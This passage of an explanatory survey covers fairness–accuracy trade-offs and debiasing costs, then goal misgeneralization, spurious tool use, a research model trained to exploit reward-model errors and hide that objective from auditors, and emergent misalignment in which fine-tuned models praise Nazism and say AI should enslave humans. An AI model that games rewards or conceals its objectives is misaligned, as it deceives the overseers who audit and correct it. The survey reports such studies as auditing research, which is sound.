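The proof is short. Let *q* be the share of applicants that the model approves, which is the same in both groups. Within a group, the number of people approved differs from the number who would repay only because of mistakes: each wrong approval adds one to the difference and each wrong refusal subtracts one. The error rate is therefore at least the gap between the two shares, so Err<sub>0</sub> ≥ |*p*<sub>0</sub> − *q*| and Err<sub>1</sub> ≥ |*p*<sub>1</sub> − *q*|. Adding these and applying the triangle inequality gives

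$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \geq |p_0 - q| + |q - p_1| \geq |p_0 - p_1|$$

With base rates of 50% and 30%, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, even if the model knows exactly who would repay. If the bank approves 40% of each group, at least 10% of its decisions in each group are wrong. If it approves 50% of each, it can be right about everyone in the first group, but at least 20% of its decisions in the second are wrong. Whatever share it approves, at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more.

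The overall error rate can hide this. If the second group makes up a tenth of the applicants, a model that approves 50% of everyone could have an overall error rate of 2%, with every mistake in the smaller group.

Settling for approximate parity lowers the limit by the difference in approval rates. If the bank accepts a gap of 5 points, the two error rates must add up to at least 15 points.

Zhao and Gordon also measured the loss of accuracy on data from the 1994 US census, in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000. They trained a network to predict who did, and used adversarial removal to hide gender from its representation. Without removal, 15.7% of the predictions were wrong, and the network's rates of predicting a high income for men and women differed by 18.9 points. A fairly strong setting cut that gap to 3.2 points and raised the error rate only to 16.6%. A setting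 ten times stronger cut the gap to 2.8 points but raised the error rate to 20.1%.

Most of the move towards parity therefore reduced accuracy only slightly. A likely explanation for the later jump in errors is that such strong removal also damaged information about income that had little to do with gender. The theorem doesn't explain the jump, because the two groups' error rates already added up to 27.5 points before any removal, well above the minimum of 19.7 that exact parity requires.

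### Fairness criteria that conflict with each other

Demographic parity is only one definition of fairness, and other definitions also conflict with each other when base rates differ between groups. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black people.

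Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined two reasonable demands on a tool like this. One is that a warning should mean the same thing for both groups, so that the same share of flagged people go on to reoffend. The other is that the groups should have equal error rates, both for people who reoffend and for people who don't. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, restate the formula that connects them:

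$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1 - PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1 - FNR)$$

Here *p* is the base rate and *PPV* is the share of flagged people who reoffend. *FNR* is the share of reoffenders that the tool misses, and *FPR* is the share of non-reoffenders that it flags. If two groups have the same *PPV* and *FNR* but different base rates, their *FPR* must differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

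In an example with the same base rates of 50% and 30%, 80% of flagged people in each group reoffend, and the tool misses 20% of each group's reoffenders. Of 100 people in the first group, 50 reoffend, and the tool flags 40 of them along with 10 people who don't. Those 10 are 20% of the group's non-reoffenders. Of 100 people in the second group, 30 reoffend, and the tool flags 24 of them along with 6 people who don't, or 8.6% of the group's 70 non-reoffenders. Someone who won't reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group.

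Kleinberg and colleagues (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, found the same kind of conflict for tools that give each person a probability. A tool is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 70% reoffend. They also wanted reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups. A tool can meet all three conditions only if its predictions are perfect or both groups reoffend at the same rate.

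These results mean that a developer who wants to remove the link between group and prediction has to specify which link, because removing one can create another. They don't measure how much accuracy is lost. The conflict may be milder in practice than in theory. Dai and Xiao describe experiments on 18 real datasets in which allowing small disparities left many models that came close to meeting all the criteria at once.

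### What the bound does not cover

Zhao and Gordon's bound applies to demographic parity, and some other criteria leave room for a perfect model. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds, under which a prediction may depend on the group only through the true answer *Y*:

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y) \quad \text{for } y \in \{0, 1\}$$

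Equalized odds requires the bank to approve both groups at the same rate among people who would repay, and likewise among people who wouldn't. A model that approved exactly the people who would repay would satisfy equalized odds but violate demographic parity, because it would approve 50% of one group and 30% of the other.

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a method of removal. The method matches the two groups' representations separately among people whose true answer is positive and among those whose true answer is negative, much as the adapted version of LEACE equalised X-rays within each diagnosis. If the match is exact, every classifier built on the representation satisfies equalized odds. The groups' approval rates can then differ by as much as their base rates do, and the lower bound on the errors falls to zero.

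That doesn't guarantee the method preserves accuracy. On one imbalanced dataset, their method was the only one tested that gave the groups equal error rates, but it lost accuracy by doing so. Dai and Xiao conclude from a wider set of results that demographic parity tends to reduce accuracy when base rates differ, but that developers can often equalize error rates across groups with little or no loss of accuracy.

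The bound may also not measure a real loss of accuracy, because it counts errors against the recorded labels, which may be wrong. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, found the comment "username is gay" marked as toxic in a widely used dataset. Suppose that 40% of each group would repay their loans, but biased records put the figures at 50% and 30%. A model that was right about every applicant would satisfy demographic parity, but an evaluation against the records would still give it an error rate of at least 10% in each group. The apparent loss of accuracy from parity would then be due to errors in the records. Nobody can rule this out by studying the records alone.

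### Why dropping a redundant feature can hurt

Removing a feature can lower a model's accuracy even when the feature adds no information to the other inputs. Khani and Liang show this in a very simple setting, where the core features determine the answer exactly and removing the spurious feature leaves them unchanged. The only remaining cause is inductive bias, which matters here because the model has fewer training examples than features.

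Their smallest example has two core features, *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub>. The right answer is *y* = 2*z*<sub>1</sub> + 2*z*<sub>2</sub>, and the spurious feature is *s* = *z*<sub>1</sub> + *a* *z*<sub>2</sub> for some number *a*. The only training example has *z* = [1, 0], so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. Among all the weights that fit this example, training picks those with the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent does roughly the same when it fits the data perfectly.

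A model without *s* has to give *z*<sub>1</sub> a weight of 2. The training example contains no information about *z*<sub>2</sub>, so its weight stays at zero, and the weights are [2, 0]. A model with *s* can instead give *z*<sub>1</sub> and *s* a weight of 1 each, which fits the example equally well and lowers the sum of squared weights from 4 to 2.

At the test point *z* = [0, 1], the right answer is 2 and *s* equals *a*. The model without *s* predicts 0, which gives a squared error of 4, while the model with *s* predicts *a*, which gives a squared error of (2 − *a*)².

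| Value of *a* | Prediction with *s* | Squared error with *s* | Squared error without *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 9 | 4 |

Dropping *s* makes the error sixteen times larger when *a* is 1.5 and cuts it by more than half when *a* is −1. Keeping *s* is better whenever *a* lies between 0 and 4. Keeping it amounts to guessing the missing weight on *z*<sub>2</sub>, and the guess may be good or bad. The developer can't tell which from the labelled training example, because *s* equals 1 there whatever *a* is.

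The general condition needs some notation. Let θ\* be the true weights of the core features, and β\* the weights that produce *s* from them. Let Π be the projection onto the directions that the training examples cover, and Σ = 𝔼[*zz*<sup>⊤</sup>] a matrix that records how much the test group varies in each direction. The model gives *s* a weight of

$$w = \frac{\beta^{*\top} \Pi\, \theta^*}{1 + \beta^{*\top} \Pi\, \beta^*}$$

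Write θ<sub>u</sub> = (*I* − Π)θ\* and β<sub>u</sub> = (*I* − Π)β\* for the parts of the two weight vectors that lie in directions the training examples never covered. Dropping *s* raises the error exactly when

$$\text{sign}(w) = \text{sign}\big(\beta_u^{\top} \Sigma\, \theta_u\big) \quad \text{and} \quad |w| < \frac{2\,\big|\beta_u^{\top} \Sigma\, \theta_u\big|}{\beta_u^{\top} \Sigma\, \beta_u}$$

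The spurious feature must relate to the answer in the same direction on unfamiliar cases as on familiar ones, and its weight must not be so large that the model badly overshoots. In the example, *w* is 1, so the two conditions reduce to *a* > 0 and *a* < 4.

Because Σ differs between groups, dropping one feature can help some people and harm others. Khani and Liang extend the example to three core features, each with a true weight of 2, and set *s* = *z*<sub>1</sub> + 2*z*<sub>2</sub> − 2*z*<sub>3</sub>. After training on [1, 0, 0], the model with *s* has effective weights of [2, 2, −2], and the model without it has weights of [2, 0, 0]. Dropping *s* raises the squared error from 0 to 4 on [0, 1, 0] and lowers it from 16 to 4 on [0, 0, 1]. It therefore reduces accuracy for a group whose members differ mainly in *z*<sub>2</sub> and improves it for a group whose members differ mainly in *z*<sub>3</sub>.

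Balancing the data doesn't prevent this. Even if *s* is statistically independent of the answer in both the training and the test data, dropping it can raise or lower the error. Khani and Liang prove that the effect depends on the core features, so it can't be predicted from the labels and spurious features alone. The exception is when a spurious feature is an exact multiple of the answer, because dropping it then never reduces the error.

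When there are several spurious features, removing one can make the model rely more on the others. Suppose the true weights are again all 2, with *s*<sub>1</sub> = *z*<sub>1</sub> − 3*z*<sub>2</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> = *z*<sub>1</sub> − 3*z*<sub>3</sub>, and the training example is [1, 0, 0]. A model with both features gives each a weight of 2/3. Without *s*<sub>2</sub>, the weight on *s*<sub>1</sub> rises to 1. On [0, 1, 0], where the correct answer is 2, the prediction then moves from −2 to −3. This is a linear counterpart of the Whac-A-Mole results on UrbanCars.

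### Gains and losses by group

Khani and Liang then tested networks on real data. In CelebA, the network learned from 1,000 labelled photographs to tell whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. It received each photograph and, as a separate input, whether the person was wearing earrings. The table gives average accuracy over 50 runs, with results for a remedy, robust self-training, in the last column.

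| People in the photograph | Share of photographs | With earrings input | Without it | Robust self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Dropping the earrings input lowered average accuracy by one point. But accuracy rose by 25.8 points for people who wore only earrings, whom the original network usually misclassified, and fell by 10.9 points for people who wore both. Whether the change counts as a small loss or a large improvement therefore depends on whether accuracy is judged by the average or by the worst-served group.

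The earrings were still visible in the photographs, so the second network may have gone on using them to some extent.

The original network was also fragile. Its accuracy fell from 83.5% to 66.7% when Khani and Liang set the earrings input to whichever value was worse for each photograph. With hair colour as an additional input, the loss was 15.4 points. Removing hair colour increased it to 16.8, which mildly supports the result about several features.

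Accuracy losses of this type should shrink as the training data grows, because more examples leave fewer gaps for a spurious feature to fill. Khani and Liang saw this with pairs of handwritten digits, where the task was to name the left digit and the right one matched it 90% of the time. With 1,000 labelled pairs, dropping the label of the right digit lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%, and the difference shrank with more pairs. More data won't shrink a loss that comes from different base rates, because it doesn't change those rates.

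The third dataset consisted of Wikipedia comments that mention groups of people with any of 17 words, such as "gay", "Chinese" and "male". Khani and Liang replaced these words with a neutral token and trained a simple classifier on 500 labelled comments. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. The gap between the words with the highest and lowest accuracy shrank from 20.5 points to 1.8 among harmless comments, and from 70.1 points to 28.4 among toxic ones.

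Accuracy changed most for comments containing the word "gay", rising by 19 points on harmless ones and falling by 40 points on toxic ones. Part of that fall is probably a real loss, because the same comment can be abusive about one group and harmless about another, and a classifier can't distinguish the two cases without information about the group. But the labels in this dataset include mistakes like the one about "username is gay", so part of the fall may come from the classifier no longer reproducing the annotators' bias. Khani and Liang don't separate these two effects.

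### Removing reliance by self-training

Robust self-training uses unlabelled examples, which are usually much cheaper to collect than labelled ones. It has three steps:

1. Train a model on the labelled examples with the spurious feature included.
2. Use that model to label a large number of unlabelled examples.
3. Train a new model, without the spurious feature, on both sets of examples.

With 50,000 unlabelled photographs, the new CelebA network reached 83.2% accuracy, close to the original's 83.5%, and changing the earrings input could no longer affect its predictions. On the handwritten digits, the new model matched the original's 92.7%. Unlabelled data helped less on the toxic comments, where the new model reached 89.6%, about halfway between the other two models. Khani and Liang attribute this to the identity-dependent comments and the biased labels, which more unlabelled text would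 not fix.

In the linear setting, the new model provably gives the same prediction as the original on every input. It learns from the unlabelled examples how *s* depends on the core features, then uses those features to compute what *s* contributed to the original prediction. In the two-feature example, its weights would be [2, *a*].

This preserves the original model's errors as well as its accuracy. If *a* is −1, the new model is just as wrong about [0, 1] as the model that used *s*. The method suits a feature that may be missing or change once the model is in use. It is less suitable for a harmful bias, because the new model can reproduce the bias from other details, as Amazon's hiring tool did. The experimental results were better than the theory suggests, since accuracy for people wearing only earrings stayed at 58.7% instead of falling back to 33.3%.

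### What debiasing costs language models

The theorems cover classifiers with one task. A general-purpose language model has thousands of tasks, and researchers usually run standard tests before and after debiasing to estimate how much accuracy it loses. Their results range from no measurable loss to severe damage.

Some of the worst results come from Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, who applied four debiasing methods to ten models with between one and seven billion parameters. They used StereoSet, a test in which each item has a context such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three possible continuations: a stereotype, its opposite and an unrelated sentence about dogs. The language modelling score (*LMS*) is the percentage of items for which the model finds a meaningful continuation likelier than the unrelated one. The stereotype score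 (*SS*) is the percentage for which it prefers the stereotype, and 50 is ideal. A combined score rewards both:

$$ICAT = LMS \times \frac{\min(SS,\ 100 - SS)}{50}$$

Each of 160 experiments tried to reduce one type of bias, and the combined score for that type improved significantly in only 20.6% of them. The scores for other types of bias got significantly worse in 31.5% of the checks. The language modelling score fell in seven of the ten models, and smaller models generally lost more. Attempts to reduce bias about professions made the combined score for professions worse, by 3.16 points on average.

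The models were small, and two of the four methods only subtracted a single direction from the representations. StereoSet is also a shaky measure. Only 78 of the items concerned religion, and Chand and colleagues acknowledge criticism that some of the test's stereotypes don't reflect harmful biases.

Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, measured ordinary abilities more directly, with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, and COPA, which asks for the likelier of two causes or effects. They tested four ways of training bias out of a model:

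- Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, here made up of answers that contradict stereotypes.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer those answers to stereotypical ones.
- Safe RLHF, which rewards answers for being helpful and penalises harmful ones.
- Task-vector editing, which trains a copy of the model to be biased, works out how its weights changed, and subtracts that change from the original.

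The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The second column gives the share of answers without a stereotype when the question didn't contain enough information to choose between two people.

| Method | Answers without a stereotype | BoolQ | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 85.4% | 94% |
| Fine-tuning | 52.1% | No change | No change |
| DPO | 58.6% | +0.3 points | −1 point |
| Safe RLHF | 46.1% | −2.0 points | +3 points |
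| Task-vector editing | 82.8% | −22.6 points | −34 points |

The methods that barely affected accuracy also did little to reduce bias. The bias score counts a guess against the stereotype as unbiased, so choosing between the two people at random would score about 50%. Task-vector editing clearly reduced the bias, but left the model at 60% on COPA, where guessing would also get 50%. Across all four models that Xu and colleagues checked, it lowered accuracy by 11 to 23 points on BoolQ and 13 to 34 on COPA, while fine-tuning and DPO never changed either score by more than 2.

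Bias can be greatly reduced with less damage than this. When Xu and colleagues told the same Llama model to reason step by step and avoid bias, 82.8% of its answers were free of stereotypes, the same as with task-vector editing. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps its abilities wherever the prompt isn't used.

Prompts can fail in realistic conditions, though. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to screen job applicants and told them not to discriminate. The instruction worked in simple tests. When the prompt also described a real company's culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female applicants.

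Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' representations. At every layer, they found the direction in which two groups' average representations differed, and moved each representation to the midpoint along it. The gaps shrank to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Mistral Small 24B lost 0.1 points, Gemma-2 27B lost 0.5, Gemma-3 27B lost 1.1 and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. Setting the representations to zero along the same directions, instead of to the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

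In later work, the loss of accuracy also depends on the method. In *BiasGym* (2025), steering a model's representations away from a bias had no effect on MMLU scores, while switching off attention heads, the components that pass information between words, lowered them by about 3% on average. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (2026) compared methods for models that take images as well as text. Its own method lowered scores on a general test by 0.93%, and two others lowered them by 2.64% and 8.85%. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) found no significant loss in general knowledge or in following instructions after debiasing a diffusion language model, which fills in a text gradually instead of writing it from left to right. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) adapted techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice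 in people, and reduced average bias to 2% with 90% accuracy on reasoning tests.

Most of these figures come from researchers introducing their own method, and they tend to report worse results for rival methods. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) reports that its method preserved general reasoning while two competitors damaged it. BiasEdit, which changes a small part of a model's weights, had a minimal effect on other tasks, according to its developers. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025), which proposes an alternative, found that BiasEdit significantly lowered the language modelling score of every model tested. Even allowing for this, so many results show only a small loss of ability that a large loss cannot be a general rule of debiasing. The size of the loss depends on the method, the model and how much bias the method removes.

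The measured loss of accuracy also depends on the test questions. A general knowledge test contains few questions whose answer depends on someone's sex, race or religion, and these are the questions a debiased model is most likely to get wrong. To test this, Wang, Phan and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions for *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025). In half of them, the right answer treats two groups differently. For instance, a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews, and a shop that bans headwear may forbid a baseball cap but must accommodate a hijab. In the other half, the right answer treats the groups the same.

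Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o had nearly perfect scores on standard fairness tests but rarely scored above 75% on the new measures. Wang and colleagues then tried four published debiasing prompts on three of the larger models, and the prompts nearly always made the models worse at recognising real differences. Some models reversed answers they had got right. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither sex was when told to be fair. This is another form of the conflict behind Zhao and Gordon's theorem, because a model that has to treat groups alike will be wrong wherever they differ.

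The effect was larger on questions about values, such as which of two insulting assumptions would do more harm. People can reasonably dispute the answer key for these questions. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences improved the answers to questions where groups differ, but also led models to distinguish between groups that they should have treated the same.

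## Whether misdirected goals come from the same source

The unintended patterns described so far make models give wrong or unfair answers. A system that takes actions can also pursue the wrong goal, and some researchers trace this to the same kind of pattern. For example, *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) attributes one broad shift towards harmful behaviour in language models to shortcut learning. If these researchers are right, removing unintended patterns would also help prevent misdirected goals, which might justify a much larger loss of accuracy. The evidence for a shared source is strong for simple game-playing agents and mixed for language models, and some misdirected goals have other causes.

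### Two goals that fit the same training

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for some outcomes, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to the reward. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define it by starting from two settings of a model's weights, θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub>. If *s* is the score that training tries to raise, the risk arises when

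$$s(f_{\theta_1}, D_{\text{train}}) \approx s(f_{\theta_2}, D_{\text{train}}) \quad \text{but} \quad s(f_{\theta_1}, D_{\text{test}}) \gg s(f_{\theta_2}, D_{\text{test}})$$

This is the problem of the two carton rules again, and inductive bias and chance decide which function the model learns.

Shah and colleagues call such a failure a misgeneralized goal only if it meets two further conditions. The model must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it to do the task well. Its actual behaviour must also be a good solution to some other task. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to desire anything.

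Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a 3D world that has to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training it shared the world with a bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It still steered well around obstacles, but it kept losing points, even though it could observe its score. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. Both are failures under distribution shift, but only the first is goal misgeneralization. The first also did more damage, because the agent scored well below zero, while an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1.

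The same thing can happen without any change to a model's weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked arithmetic examples with two unknowns. In each, the computer prompts for both values and then calculates. Given 6 + 2, the model output "What's 6?" before giving the answer, 8. All ten examples fit both "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something first."

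Deciding whether behaviour is competent enough to count as pursuing a goal takes some judgment. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose a statistical test. For a path τ through an environment, they compare

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\, \eta(R) \quad \text{and} \quad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\, \eta(d)$$

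The left-hand sum is the probability that a system pursuing a goal *R* would take the path, averaged over possible goals with weights η. The right-hand sum is the probability that a system following a fixed rule *d* from observations to actions would take it, averaged over such rules. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward and the left-hand sum is larger on average.

Langosco and colleagues tried this on paths they generated on a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that reliably led to the goal's former location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, as did paths that found the goal wherever it was. Paths that wandered until they crossed a memorised route had a 7% probability. The calculation soon becomes infeasible in larger environments, so in practice researchers judge an agent's goals by watching what it does.

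### The coin at the end of the level

The classic demonstration is a 2021 experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only way to score. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

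Success rates alone don't show this clearly, because the coin is often on the way to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the training, reports that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Going to the coin, going to the wall and going right had all earned the same reward in training. To find out which goal the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. Its training had also used a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and in a test on 950 images, the presence of a visible coin made no significant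 difference to them. Two networks trained together on the same levels had therefore learned different wrong goals.

Langosco and colleagues broke the correlation by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, which made the agent much more likely to go for it. Adding more such levels helped further. This approach worked less well in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner learned to head for the corner, and so did agents trained with the cheese anywhere within a region around it, unless that region was quite large.

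In another maze, an agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. That is a mistake only if the developer cared about lines rather than yellow things, so whether a goal is misgeneralized depends on someone's purpose, just as it does for whether a correlation is spurious.

A misdirected goal like this has the same structure as a shortcut, and the same remedy, but the error extends over a whole course of action. A classifier that mistakes a watermark for a carton produces one wrong label, whereas the CoinRun agent used the jumping and dodging it had learned to reach the wrong place. Improving such a system can make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that predicts the results of its possible actions and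 scores them with a learned estimate of reward. If the estimate is biased, better predictions make the agent more effective at reaching the wrong outcome.

Running to the right is a very simple goal, though, and a critic could call it a shortcut that happens to control a game character. CoinRun shows that an unintended pattern can direct competent behaviour, but not that the agent planned anything.

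### Agents that search the web for no reason

Language models that use tools can learn a similar shortcut. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The model could search the web, which helps with the facts, or run Python code, which helps with the maths. In each training run, they attached an irrelevant cue to all the factual questions and none of the maths problems. In a test, they attached the same cue to maths problems, for which searching is useless. The table shows how often the model searched anyway.

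| Cue on factual questions in training | Harder maths, with cue | Harder maths, without | School maths, with cue | School maths, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (tested with the web-index label) | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| A label like a web-index reference | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| The word "reference" as a tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| An instruction on how to format the answer | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

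The largest effect, 39.2 percentage points, hardly changed accuracy on school maths, which was 83.0% with the web-index label and 84.4% without it. A developer who checked only final answers would probably have missed the problem. The formatting instruction was easier to catch because it lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 81.6%.

When Yang, Zhang and colleagues added code-like cues to the maths problems, the model's use of Python on factual questions did not rise meaningfully. They suggest that an agent forms these shortcuts only for a tool it has learned to use well. During training, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on maths. In a further experiment, search-like cues on the maths problems didn't increase Python use either, which supports their explanation, though two tools are weak evidence for a general rule. The cue's meaning also matters,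 since code-like cues on factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points.

If the rule holds more widely, training that makes agents more capable will also make them more prone to such shortcuts. In this case, Yang, Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem by having another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracting reward when it wasn't. The searches fell back to almost zero.

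Nothing suggests that the agent was trying to achieve anything with the unnecessary search, and its overall aim was still to answer the question. The search came from a spurious correlation that affected the agent's behaviour over several steps without producing a misdirected goal.

### A hidden objective built on purpose

A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour but that the model doesn't disclose when asked. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a language model with one to test whether auditors could detect it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, which are trained to score another model's answers so that the scores can serve as the reward in training.

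Researchers first trained a model on synthetic documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Next they trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, although its training had never rewarded it for doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified the objective.

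The five extra errors matter most here. "Do these 47 things" and "do whatever reward models like" would have earned the same reward in training, just as "go right" and "go to the coin" did in CoinRun. The model generalized in line with the broader rule, but it could apply that rule to the five new errors only because it had read about them. Its objective therefore came from both the rewarded behaviour and knowledge that the researchers had taught it.

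In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. When they used DPO to favour high-scoring answers, the new model, like the original, exploited five errors that they had kept out of its training. A version that only imitated high-scoring answers generalized less well.

A sparse autoencoder revealed one internal feature that was active when the model added a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. These habits have nothing in common except that the documents described them as favoured by reward models, so the shared feature is some evidence of a common mechanism. However, the same feature also responded to chemistry and technology in the original Llama, which weakens this evidence.

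The model learned to hide its objective through separate training. Before that training, it readily described the objective under automated questioning. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained it to prefer answers that concealed the objective, after which it almost never revealed it, even when the questioner already knew what it was. Prompts that had the model write the user's side of a conversation, or describe the assistant in the third person, also stopped working. In the original model, the first method had revealed something about the errors in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%.

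The experiment shows that a language model can have a hidden objective and that auditors can sometimes find it. Because the researchers deliberately gave the model the objective and made it secretive, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce a hidden objective by accident.

### Emergent misalignment as a link between a task and a persona

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. Unlike the hidden objective, it surprised the researchers who found it. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with insecure code and no warning. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions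 unrelated to code. For instance, it asserted that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and offered dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions, while GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time after the same fine-tuning.

The 20% figure is probably somewhat high. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original researchers picked the eight questions after seeing the answers, because those answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. An increase from 0% to 6% still needs an explanation.

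Gilligan-Lee and colleagues explain it through personas, the characters that a language model can write as, such as a patient teacher or a villain. The probability that a fine-tuned model gives answer *y* to prompt *x* is a sum over personas *p*:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{p} P(y \mid x, p)\, P(p \mid x)$$

The first factor is how likely each persona is to give that answer, and the second is how likely the model is to adopt that persona for that prompt. Suppose that a malicious persona would give harmful answers 80% of the time and that no other persona ever would. If the model adopts it for one everyday question in a thousand, 0.08% of its answers are harmful. If fine-tuning raises that share to 25%, then 20% of its answers are harmful, even though no persona has changed its behaviour. (These numbers are invented to match the result.)

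Fine-tuning could raise the share because a malicious programmer would have written all 6,000 answers. In Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' terms, the choice of data is a confounder because it determined both the task and the persona. The two therefore always occur together, and the examples fit "write insecure code" and "be malicious" equally well.

Their main evidence is a comparison by Betley and colleagues, who kept the code the same but had the user ask for security flaws for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Models trained on this version didn't show the broad misalignment. However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Conditional misalignment*, that it can reappear when a prompt resembles the training data.

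An experiment with number sequences seems to be stronger evidence. Betley and colleagues told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue 14,927 sequences, which it often did with numbers like 666 and 911. They deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the numbers alone. The fine-tuned model was again misaligned, especially when a question had the same format as the training data. Fine-tuning on sequences from a model told to be helpful, or given no instruction, produced almost no misalignment. The task was harmless in all three cases, and only the persona that produced the sequences differed.

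In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined features inside four models and found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened those related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. When they strengthened single features by hand in models without this fine-tuning, up to 62% of the answers became misaligned. Adjusting the features in misaligned models brought the models' behavior nearly back to normal. They also searched a million web pages from a training collection for text related to these features and found stories about villains and domination. Developers don't want a model to behave like those villains, but a model that couldn't represent them would be worse at understanding fiction.

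The formula proves very little, since it holds for any way of dividing up a model's behaviour. It does not imply the substantive claim, which is that training on code raises the probability of the malicious persona for every prompt, including questions about cooking or history.

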